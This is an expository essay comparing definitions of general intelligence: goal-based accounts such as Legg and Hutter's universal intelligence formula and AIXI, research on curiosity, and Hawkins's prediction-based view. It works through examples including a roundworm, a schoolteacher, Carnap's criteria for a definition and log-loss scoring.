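# Curiosity, Goals and the Definition of General Intelligence

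## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

General intelligence is intellectual competence across many kinds of problem rather than one. Researchers disagree about what else it requires. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) puts accurate prediction first and adds the ability to benefit from it. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik treats curious exploration as a distinct form of intelligence.

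Two cases show how these views differ. The first is a hypothetical retired schoolteacher who spends twenty years trying to find out who wrote an anonymous medieval poem. Nobody pays her, and the answer will change only a few footnotes. The second is *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons that feeds mostly on bacteria. On a fresh patch, the worm searches close by for about fifteen minutes, then abruptly sets off in large, directed movements. According to *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015), this strategy works better in the long run than crawling towards the smell of food, because the worm gathers information about food as it goes. A network of three neurons could plausibly carry it out.

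The worm does one thing well. The schoolteacher has had to learn old handwriting and a dead dialect, weigh sources that contradict each other, give up a theory she liked, and work out which archive might hold the next clue. "Pursuing a goal" describes both of them, though loosely. Natural selection shaped the worm's search, and the worm probably doesn't want anything. The schoolteacher chose her question and may replace it with a better one halfway through. If we count goals reached, the worm succeeds most days, while she may never succeed. Someone who defines intelligence by goals can reply that range is what matters, and that she could handle hundreds of problems that would defeat the worm. But on that view her curiosity counts only for the skills she gained from it, and other researchers think this leaves out what most needs explaining, which is why she went looking at all. George Loewenstein,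 an economist and psychologist interviewed for Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016), called people's strong attraction to information with no outside benefit a theoretical puzzle.

Three questions are in dispute. Is intelligence a capacity for reaching goals? Is curiosity a distinct form of intelligence, or a motive that an intelligent being may lack? Can a definition that leaves out goals still distinguish intelligent systems from other systems?

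### Held, attributed and test goals

A goal is a state or outcome that behaviour aims at, or that someone uses to judge whether behaviour succeeded. This definition covers at least three different things, and much of the argument depends on which one a writer means.

An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so predicts the system's behaviour. For example, someone who says that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees will correctly predict that the heating comes on when a window is opened in January. The observer doesn't have to claim anything about how the thermostat works inside, which may only involve a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit.

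A chess program has a better claim to a goal of its own. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel discusses AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in her lecture notes. For Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, it shows that a completely incurious agent can gain knowledge, since its training rewarded it strictly for winning. Winning fixes the values by which the program chooses its moves, so winning is a held goal: one that the system itself has and that drives what it does. (Whether a program has goals in the full sense in which a person does is a further question, and the label leaves it open.)

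A test goal is a goal that an examiner sets in order to score a system, whether or not the system shares that goal. In a school exam, for example, the examiner wants correct answers and gives marks for them, while the candidate may want a university place, or may want to leave early and play football.

All of these can apply to one system and still differ. A spectator may predict a dozen moves by assuming the chess program is trying to keep its bishops, although it values bishops only for their effect on its chances of winning. A tester may then score the same program on puzzles solved per minute, a task nobody trained it for.

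"Intelligence without goals" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean intelligence without a held goal, as in a system that pursues nothing, such as a reference program that answers whatever someone types and then sits idle. An examiner could still mark its answers. It could also mean intelligence without an attributed goal, where talk of aims helps no one predict the behaviour. A stranger watching the schoolteacher call up manuscripts might be unable to predict her behaviour this way, even though she knows exactly what she is after. If it means intelligence without a test goal, there is no standard of success, and it is hard to see how one system could be more intelligent than another.

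People on opposite sides of this dispute can easily mean different things by "goals". The essayist Venkatesh Rao contrasts thinking as a tool with thinking for its own sake, and in *Intelligence Reconsidered* he complains that people who see only the tool become obsessed with the goals an AI might pursue. His complaint is about held goals, in particular those that lie outside the thinking itself. A psychologist who answers that nobody can measure ability without setting a task is defending test goals, so both may be right.

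Two established definitions of human intelligence that appear in Chen's review differ on the same point. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined measurable intelligence as what intelligence tests test, so the examiner supplies the standard. Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as the set of abilities a person needs to attain success in life, however that person defines it within his or her own society, so the standard comes from a goal the person holds. The schoolteacher could do very well by Sternberg's definition if she finds her poet, but her IQ score would not depend on whether she does.

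### Kinds of curiosity

Curiosity is a motivation to obtain information or understanding, whether or not it brings any other benefit. On a common view, the absence of another benefit distinguishes curiosity from information-seeking in general. Kidd and Hayden give the example of a gambler who pays a small amount to learn how a bet will turn out before choosing it, and who wants that information because of the money.

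They are not satisfied with this distinction and prefer to speak loosely of a drive for information, because an observer often cannot tell which motive is at work. A rhesus monkey will perform a colour-discrimination task for the chance to look around. It may like looking, or it may expect the view to be useful. In the terms above, an observer would attribute the same goal to the monkey whichever of these goals it held. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by changing the animal's needs. Nagel recounts an experiment in which researchers dropped clams and plastic toys into octopus tanks. Hungry octopuses touched the clams more than sated ones did, but both groups explored the toys equally eagerly. Hunger is therefore a poor explanation of their interest in the toys, though the result doesn't prove that octopuses are curious.

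The standard division of exploration into specific and diversive comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's 1966 article in *Science*, cited here in its Spanish translation, *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970). Specific exploration begins when an animal lacks a piece of information and the uncertainty disturbs it, so it turns to sources that can supply that information. Diversive exploration is a search for stimulation from any source that offers about the right amount of novelty, surprise or complexity. Kidd and Hayden illustrate specific exploration with monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles without any food reward, and diversive exploration with rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze.

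Berlyne had experimental grounds for separating specific from diversive exploration. He showed people pairs of figures and asked which they wanted to see again. They tended to choose the more complex figure after looking for a second or less, and the simpler one after three seconds or more. Berlyne thought the short look left their curiosity unsatisfied, whereas the longer look largely satisfied it, so they chose by something closer to aesthetic taste. He kept the word "curiosity" for the state behind specific exploration and thought diversive exploration had quite different causes. Later writers spoke of "diversive curiosity" anyway, and usage has remained inconsistent. A scoping review of the psychological literature, *Dimensions, Measures, and Contexts in Psychological Investigations of Curiosity*, counted 34 articles, 14% of its sample, that treated curiosity as a single thing.

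Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, explained curiosity as a kind of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. A small amount of information makes it stronger. Kidd and Hayden describe an experiment by Kang and co-workers that supports this. People were least curious about a trivia question when they had no clue about the answer or were already sure of it, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence. Some paid to see an answer that they could have had free after the session.

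To perceive a gap, a person must be able to think about what is missing. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) explains that curious people build a concept of the unknown thing from concepts they already have. The schoolteacher doesn't know who wrote the poem, but she can think about "the author of this poem", and she knows a fair amount about what an answer would have to fit, such as a date, a dialect and perhaps a patron.

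The theory is hard to apply to her because it concerns a brief state, and twenty years spent on one poem looks like something else. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) defines curiosity as the desire to answer specific questions that capture attention, and attention wanders. In experiments by the same group, people who had failed to solve a puzzle would click repeatedly or do an unrelated chore to see the solution immediately. Fewer were willing to do so a day later.

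Ady and colleagues suggest how a lasting interest could connect short episodes of curiosity. An episode of specific curiosity ends when the person gets the answer or becomes distracted, but the interest remains. By an interest they mean a store of knowledge about a subject together with a sense that the subject is worth the time. The interest steers attention towards new gaps in knowledge, and filling those gaps may in turn strengthen the interest. They present this loop as a hypothesis, with only early evidence behind it. It still lets us define focused curiosity as curiosity sustained on one particular question or gap in knowledge, as opposed to a general appetite for novelty. Focused curiosity may consist of many short episodes, so long as a lasting interest keeps bringing the person back to the same question.

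A similar contrast appears outside the laboratory. In *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, Zhou, Patankar and colleagues (2024) traced the paths of 482,760 readers through Wikipedia. Some readers, whom they call hunters, moved among closely linked articles, while others, the busybodies, ranged widely over loosely connected ones. The trails don't show why people read what they did, and a tight trail could just as well come from a student researching an essay. But in an earlier laboratory study of 149 people, those with tighter trails tended to have a stronger urge to eliminate gaps in their knowledge.

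That urge does not guarantee good thinking. The education researcher Punya Mishra reports findings that link gap-closing curiosity to errors, confusion and a willingness to believe false information. In *The darker side of curiosity*, Mishra warns that a person who badly wants an answer may stop at the first one that relieves the discomfort. So the schoolteacher's persistence does not by itself establish her intelligence, and anyone who counts curiosity as a form of intelligence has to address how well curious people judge what they find.

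### Carnap's tests for a definition

It would help to know what a good definition of intelligence should do. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this problem with the word "probability". He called his method explication, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing its task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He thought such a transformation could be more or less satisfactory, but not correct or incorrect, and he offered four tests of how satisfactory it is. Chen applies these tests to intelligence.

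Similarity to ordinary use comes first. The new concept should serve in most of the cases where people used the old word. Defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres would be exact and easy to apply, but unrelated to what anyone means by the word. The fit can still be fairly loose. Biologists improved their science when they stopped counting whales as fish, even though this went against common usage.

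An exact definition needs terms with one clear meaning. Chen faults the Cambridge Dictionary for explaining intelligence through "understanding" and "learning well", which are about as unclear as "intelligence" itself. If the definition is used to compare people with machines, its terms must also mean the same thing for both. "Memory" may not, because an engineer can add more of it to a computer.

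A concept is fruitful if scientists can use it to state general laws, as physicists do with temperature. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, then dropped it because they didn't find the laws they expected. Chen looks for two signs of fruitfulness: researchers can test for the property with reasonable resources, and whoever does better on the test also tends to do better in similar real-world situations. The second sign requires a test goal, meaning a standard for what counts as doing better, but the system being tested need not hold that goal itself.

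Simplicity matters least, and decides only between candidates that are otherwise about equal.

IQ scores show how the four tests of a definition can conflict. The scores have been very fruitful for studying humans, in education and law as well as psychology. But if intelligence is defined as the score, infants and animals have none. Developers can also build a program that does well on IQ test items and little else, so its score doesn't predict its performance on other tasks. Chen concludes that a definition should have no serious deficiency on any of the four tests. Carnap was less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he treated each test as a matter of degree and not as a necessary condition, so a poor result on one can be weighed against good results on the others.

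Carnap also found that scholars used the word "probability" both for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and for how often something happens in the long run. Those who attacked each other's definitions were often defining different things. The same could be true of intelligence, if one side means success at a task and the other means what keeps the schoolteacher in the archive.

The tests also clarify what it could mean to call a definition without goals empty. The definition might be so vague that every system qualifies, which is a failure of exactness. Or it might be clear but lead to no measurement, prediction or law, which is a failure of fruitfulness. Poor similarity to the ordinary concept is a separate fault. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with a sharper one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied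 that the original problem often arose from vague wording. A definition of intelligence that drops goals could be open to Strawson's objection and still have plenty of content.

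## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *Basic Questions*, a set of answers for general readers dated 2007. Others have built on this definition. McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines had intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees. He therefore refused to answer yes or no when asked whether a machine is intelligent. He considered a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs impressively using only mechanisms researchers already understand.

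The word "computational" in McCarthy's definition matters because many things besides thinking help people reach their goals. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* imagines that Bill Gates gives its writer ten billion dollars. The writer can now achieve far more, but hardly anyone would say he has become more intelligent. The essay solves this problem by dividing what an agent can achieve by the resources it uses. McCarthy's definition is simpler because it excludes money as a non-computational resource.

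McCarthy's definition is less clear about a machine that wins by sheer computing power. He thought chess programs made up for a lack of understanding with huge amounts of calculation. He took this as a sign that their designers didn't know the mechanisms for doing the job efficiently, so he cared about more than winning. He also admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent.

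Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), accepts McCarthy's definition but thinks "achieving goals" needs explaining. In *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton (2020) describes a goal-achieving system as one that we understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Someone who lives with a thermostat can usefully think of it as having a goal, but someone repairing it has to think about its parts instead. Matuschak notes in *Rich Sutton* that the idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom having a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards a system. Since observers attribute the goals in this account, Sutton doesn't have to settle whether the thermostat "really" has one.

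One worry is that an observer could attribute a goal to anything. Sutton's earlier essay *Mind is About Information* (2001) gives the example of a rock that "chooses" to do nothing, which makes sense only if we suppose that its purpose is to sit still. The essay borrows a better criterion from the psychologist William James, that a purposive system varies its means to reach a fixed end. An air bubble rising through water stays trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog keeps trying things until it finds a way round. If we suppose that each wants to reach the surface, we will predict that both escape. We will be wrong about the bubble but right about the frog, even if we know nothing about the frog's muscles. So the usefulness of attributing a goal depends partly on facts about the system.

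Whether a system has goals also depends on what the observer knows, which is awkward for a definition of intelligence. A biologist with a full wiring diagram of the roundworm might not need to talk about its goals. But the schoolteacher would be no less intelligent if a neuroscientist mapped her whole brain. Sutton could reply that it would still be easier, for nearly every purpose, to predict her by asking what she is trying to find out.

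### From seventy definitions to one

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions, about half from psychologists and the rest from AI researchers, reference works and professional groups. They found that the definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, relate it to the agent's success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

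Goals are less prominent in the collection than this suggests. Longman's dictionary defines intelligence as "the ability to learn, understand, and think about things", and doesn't mention success. The psychologist Lewis Terman defines it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. The psychologist Cyril Burt wanted to measure intelligence in a way that ruled out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like", which would presumably rule out curiosity too.

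*Universal Intelligence*, a longer paper from the same year (Legg and Hutter, 2007), handles such cases by treating learning, reasoning and abstract thought as causes and intelligence as their effect. An agent that couldn't reason would do worse in many environments, so a definition based on success covers reasoning without naming it. Legg and Hutter reply to a psychologist who had defined intelligence as knowledge and the capacity for it that a library contains a lot of knowledge but isn't intelligent, and that knowledge has to be usable for some purpose. They are right about the library, but their general argument works only if understanding is part of intelligence because of what it lets an agent do, and people who reject the goal-based view deny that.

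Legg and Hutter also consider an agent with no objective. They allow that it might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. That is a good reason to leave such an agent out of a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks intelligence.

### The formula for universal intelligence

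To make the definition exact, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. They chose rewards because an examiner can't explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines, but can reward the right behaviour.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

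The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and Σ means we add up the results for all the environments.

The reward term, V, has to weigh early reward against later reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning only 0.2 a turn, and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36. They are level at turn 640, and the explorer leads after that. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment's schedule of rewards then determines how much early success counts. Exploration improves the score only through the reward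 it eventually brings.

The sum covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance. The range has to be wide because intelligence is more than skill at one task. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played at his level, would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

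K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string of zeros and ones has high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight.

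If there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4 bits, their weights would be 1/4 and 1/16.

| | Reward in the 2-bit environment | Reward in the 4-bit environment | Weighted score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.65 |

Agent A's weighted score is 0.9 × 1/4 plus 0.1 × 1/16, or 0.231. Agent B's is 0.5 × 1/4 plus 0.8 × 1/16, or 0.175. Agent A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B does better if the two environments count equally. A ranks higher whenever the simpler environment counts for more than 1.75 times as much as the other, and a one-bit difference in complexity is enough to make that happen. The ranking thus depends on a prior decision about which environments matter most.

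Legg and Hutter base that decision on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is in a similar position, and the weights ensure that, on average, it gains by betting on simplicity. They are not meant to track difficulty. A very complex environment can be easy if it pays the full reward whatever the agent does. (The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, and critics have charged that this makes the measure arbitrary.)

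### Whose goals the formula uses

The environment produces the reward. The agent, π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter's examples include an algorithm that outputs the digits of a square root. Such an algorithm isn't trying to earn reward, but the formula scores it like any other agent.

So the formula uses test goals. Legg and Hutter often describe the agent as trying to maximise its reward, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether it is trying. A high-scoring agent will look as if it wants the reward, and by Sutton's criterion an observer could reasonably attribute that goal to it, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent holds the goal.

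Legg and Hutter considered putting the reward inside the agent, since human pain and pleasure seem to be internal. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment.

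The measure mixes ability with responsiveness to the examiner's rewards, so an able agent with other interests gets a low score, like an exam candidate who leaves early to play football. Legg and Hutter mention a related problem in tests on animals, where it is hard to separate solving a task from working out what the task is. The schoolteacher's skill with old manuscripts would raise her score in any environment that rewards it, but choosing a question worth spending twenty years on would not in itself add to her score.

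### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier. He and Legg derived the measure from it. AIXI considers every computable environment that is consistent with its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Other agents may do better in some environments, but not in the weighted total. AIXI's top score follows from how Legg and Hutter built the measure, so it isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. No one can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, and the planning would be infeasible even if one could.

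AIXI explores in order to increase its expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI starts out very uncertain about its environment, so actions that reduce the uncertainty tend to raise its expected reward later. Once it is certain enough, it stops exploring, whereas an agent that received a bonus for novelty might continue. AIXI is more like Kidd and Hayden's gambler, who pays for information in order to win money, although other theorists have designed variants of AIXI that seek knowledge for its own sake.

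Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and eleven others. It considers how AI might develop after it reaches human level. The report uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all of them. They say that they don't use the score literally. They use it as a continuous scale of intelligence, with AIXI at the end point, to discuss the distance between AGI and ASI without defining an exact threshold for either.

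In practice, Genewein and colleagues describe the levels by comparison with people. An ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The formula gives these comparisons a theoretical background, but nobody calculates a score from it. They also acknowledge another weakness: AIXI is not computable, so it falls outside the set of environments it can consider and can't model itself as part of the world. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this. A critic may also say that average performance across all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the tasks to those of current and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many results about AIXI's optimality.

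### The case for the view

A definition based on goals can cover very different creatures and machines. An IQ score only ranks someone against other people, so it is little help in comparing two machines when one is thousands of times more capable than the other. The universal intelligence measure applies to anything that receives information and acts, whatever its senses or internal construction.

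The requirement of a wide range of environments also means that survival alone doesn't count as intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. They also compare Deep Blue with a very simple learning program, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The program takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. The roundworm would presumably do badly for the same reason as Deep Blue.

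How people would score is less clear. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Leaving this open is awkward for them, since human beings are the standard case of intelligence and Carnap's first test is similarity to ordinary use.

The definition is very exact. Because it is an equation, mathematicians can prove results about it, and a critic can say which term is wrong. It is not a practical test, since K is incomputable and an examiner could only try an agent on a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can never check for every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests,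 someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Programs built only to do well on IQ tests exploit the same weakness in defining intelligence by a fixed set of tests.

Perhaps the best argument for this view is that it explains why intelligence matters. An agent with a high score could do useful work in many settings, and Legg and Hutter say this would be true whether or not we called it intelligent. Understanding, creativity and consciousness concern them only so far as they affect performance. They would even accept a machine that looked up all its answers in an impossibly large table, if it succeeded across a wide range of environments. This position is reasonable for people whose stated aim is to build powerful and flexible machines, but it will be less persuasive to someone who wants to know what goes on when a person thinks well.

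### Wang's objection and a reply

Pei Wang, a computer scientist, thinks the goal-based view leaves out how a system copes when it doesn't know enough. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while operating with "insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge if it doesn't already know a perfect procedure for the problem, and insufficient resources if it lacks the time such a procedure would take. It must also deal with new tasks on any subject, whenever they arrive.

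Wang objects to defining intelligence by problem-solving because nobody can say which problems should count. If all of them do, an ordinary sorting program is intelligent, and "artificial intelligence" is just another name for automation. If a problem counts only when human minds alone can solve it, it stops counting as soon as a machine solves it. People also don't usually think it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, even when this works perfectly. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, like an animal's instinct, though he accepts that instinct can work better where the environment hardly changes.

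He also counts a system as adapting if it adjusts sensibly in light of its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Legg and Hutter partly agree. They imagine a game in which a stranger points to one $10 note after another and hands each over if the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say "yes", but this time the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A dim player who said "no" would have survived. They conclude that intelligence depends on choosing the action most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, and they allow for bad luck by averaging over environments.

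The sharpest disagreement is about resources. AIXI has unlimited computing power, and Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limits, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor would a rat with human-level abilities be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows has a time limit, explicit or implicit, and that exhaustive search, which is basically what AIXI does, isn't what people mean by intelligence. The rat example shows that we don't divide ability by brain size, but not that we ignore how a system reaches its answers.

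Wang's point about limited knowledge is a weaker objection, because Legg and Hutter's agents also start without knowing which environment they are in, and they earn more reward if they learn quickly. Wang further objects that in this framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. Taken literally, this is mistaken. The environment responds to everything the agent has done, and only the rule by which it responds stays fixed. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent gives up a small reward to climb a playground slide, and its new position lets it earn a larger one by sliding down. Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of their definition and doesn't call it wrong, but he doubts that it is fruitful or similar to ordinary usage.

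The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published Wang's paper and, in 2020, responses to it, along with Sutton's defence of McCarthy. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept much of Wang's definition. They agree that achieving goals isn't enough, since nematode worms, which they call "Resilient Idiots", thrive on simple strategies in a stable environment. But they think that Wang's definition excludes some systems that are plainly intelligent, and that success at tasks should count for more.

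One of Crosby and Shevlin's examples is the honeybee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and a record of its own speed and direction. It rarely lacks the resources to navigate, and they argue that this is because its equipment is so sophisticated. The other is a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself, copes badly with uncertainty, and depends entirely on other people.

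The bee is the weaker example. Wang counts only adaptation within a single lifetime, so he can attribute much of the bee's skill to instinct. Crosby and Shevlin recognise that navigation is only one task, and turn instead to an imaginary expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. The composer is a stronger example, but he is a problem for Legg and Hutter too, because one brilliant skill, like Deep Blue's chess, adds very little to a sum over all environments. He seems intelligent more because of the complexity of what he achieves than the range of things he can do. Crosby and Shevlin want the definition to give complexity more prominence, though they don't say how much.

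The schoolteacher fits Wang's definition better than the composer does. She has fragmentary evidence and limited time, and she gave up a theory she liked. If her evidence justified the change, Wang can count it as intelligent even if she never finds her poet. Legg and Hutter can also give her credit, but only for the rewards that the same habits of mind would be expected to earn across all their environments.

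## Intelligence as modelling and prediction, with no goals of its own

In *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to neuroscience, defines intelligence as "the ability to learn a model of the world". A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. Hawkins leaves achievement out of his definition, and he thinks a system's goals, if it has any, are a separate matter.

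Hawkins starts his argument with anatomy. The neocortex is a wrinkled sheet of brain tissue about 2.5 millimetres thick and the size of a large dinner napkin when smoothed out. Hawkins credits it with vision, language, mathematics, engineering and almost everything else people call intelligent. The rest of the brain, which he calls the "old brain", supplies hunger, fear and the other drives. A crocodile, which has no proper neocortex, can find its way around and care for its young, but Hawkins sees nothing close to human intelligence in it.

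The neocortex has similar circuits in the regions that handle sight, touch and language, and in blind people the visual region takes on other functions. Hawkins infers that the whole neocortex runs one general learning method, which builds a model from whatever signals it receives. This method has no built-in preference for food over tigers. In one of his examples, the old brain registers hunger, and the neocortex identifies two routes to food without favouring either, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the tigers with alarm, which rules out the field.

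Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map. People can use a map for different purposes or not at all, but "a map has no motivations on its own". The comparison only concerns motives, since a paper map can't learn and so isn't intelligent by his definition. He concludes that a machine without motives could be just as intelligent, and that engineers would have to add any motives deliberately. They would often want to, for example so that construction robots sent to Mars would work instead of sitting idle.

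Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the book, accepts much of this but corrects the anatomy. Birds and reptiles, including crocodiles, have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and some "old" parts of the human brain can equally be said to be involved in language. Byrnes would instead divide the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Hawkins can accept the correction, because his definition requires only some division between learning about the world and caring about it.

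### Choosing what to think about

Byrnes raised a more serious doubt in the discussion after his review. He agrees that a world model and a motive are different things, but he suspects that a system with only a world model would never become very competent.

He pictures the neocortex as a large collection of small predictive models. Each gains influence when its predictions come true and when it leads to reward. Without reward, a model's influence depends only on its accuracy, and some predictions make themselves true. If a brain is connected to an arm, it can make either "I will move my arm" or "I will keep my arm still" come true by acting on it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

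Byrnes thinks this problem also affects thinking, so it could matter even for a machine that only answers questions and has no arm. "When I meet a problem like this, I will try a simple case first" is also a prediction that makes itself true. A system needs some way to favour the habits of thought that work, or it can't learn to break a problem into parts or give up on a dead end. Hard questions need those habits, although the answer to an easy one may just come to mind.

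One of his examples is a robot building a colony on Mars. The colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which the robot doesn't have. As the robot considers ways to get some, it has to treat certain ideas as more promising than others long before anything is built, so it must evaluate ideas while it is still thinking. The same applies to the schoolteacher with her anonymous poem. She knows the poem's dialect well because she chose to spend years on it rather than on, say, the chemistry of ink. Her model of the poem depends on what she chose to study, and making that choice looks like pursuing a goal she holds.

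Part of Hawkins's best answer is that the goals that shaped a model need not belong to the system that has it. A surveyor has reasons for mapping one valley and not another, but the map itself has no goals. Large language models are a stronger example. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers choose a huge body of text, and the program repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program to make the actual next word more probable. The program learns to give more weight to the earlier words that help it predict, which is a kind of selective attention shaped only by prediction error. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that most other techniques in modern AI are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from this one process. If he is right, a learner can become quite capable without choosing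 what it studies. It still depends on other people's choices, because the people who wrote the text were mostly trying to find something out or get something done.

Hawkins could add that choosing what to think about depends largely on prediction. The schoolteacher's model of the world includes archives, so she can predict that a cathedral's account books would probably settle the date of the poem and that another year studying the ink would settle nothing. "If I try a simple case first, I will probably see the pattern" is also a prediction. But prediction can't make the pattern worth seeing, so Byrnes seems right that some preference has to operate while a person thinks. That preference can be as simple as a wish to find out, and most of the skill would still lie in the model.

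Byrnes doesn't claim to have proved his case, and he allows that a system might manage without reward. How far prediction alone can go is partly an empirical question. Language models provide some evidence, because researchers can measure how well the models predict separately from their other abilities.

### Log loss and perplexity

Predictors are usually scored using surprisal. If a predictor gave probability p to what happened, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits. An outcome given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one given 1/4 has 2 bits, and one given 1/1024 has 10 bits. Log loss is the average surprisal over all predictions, so lower is better. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss. A perplexity of 2 means the predictor did as well as one that always gave a probability of 1/2 to each of two options, one of them correct.

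Suppose four words of the schoolteacher's poem are illegible. Two programs assign probabilities to the possible words, and then someone finds a clean copy.

| | Probabilities given to the four correct words | Surprisal (bits) | Log loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| Program B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1/1024 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 10 | 2.61 | 6.12 |

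The word that Program B rated most likely was correct three times out of four. Program A's may have been correct only twice, if it rated some other word higher in each of the last two cases. Program A still gets the better score, because Program B gave the correct fourth word a probability close to zero. Log loss penalises misplaced confidence heavily, and a predictor gets its best expected score by giving the probabilities that its evidence supports.

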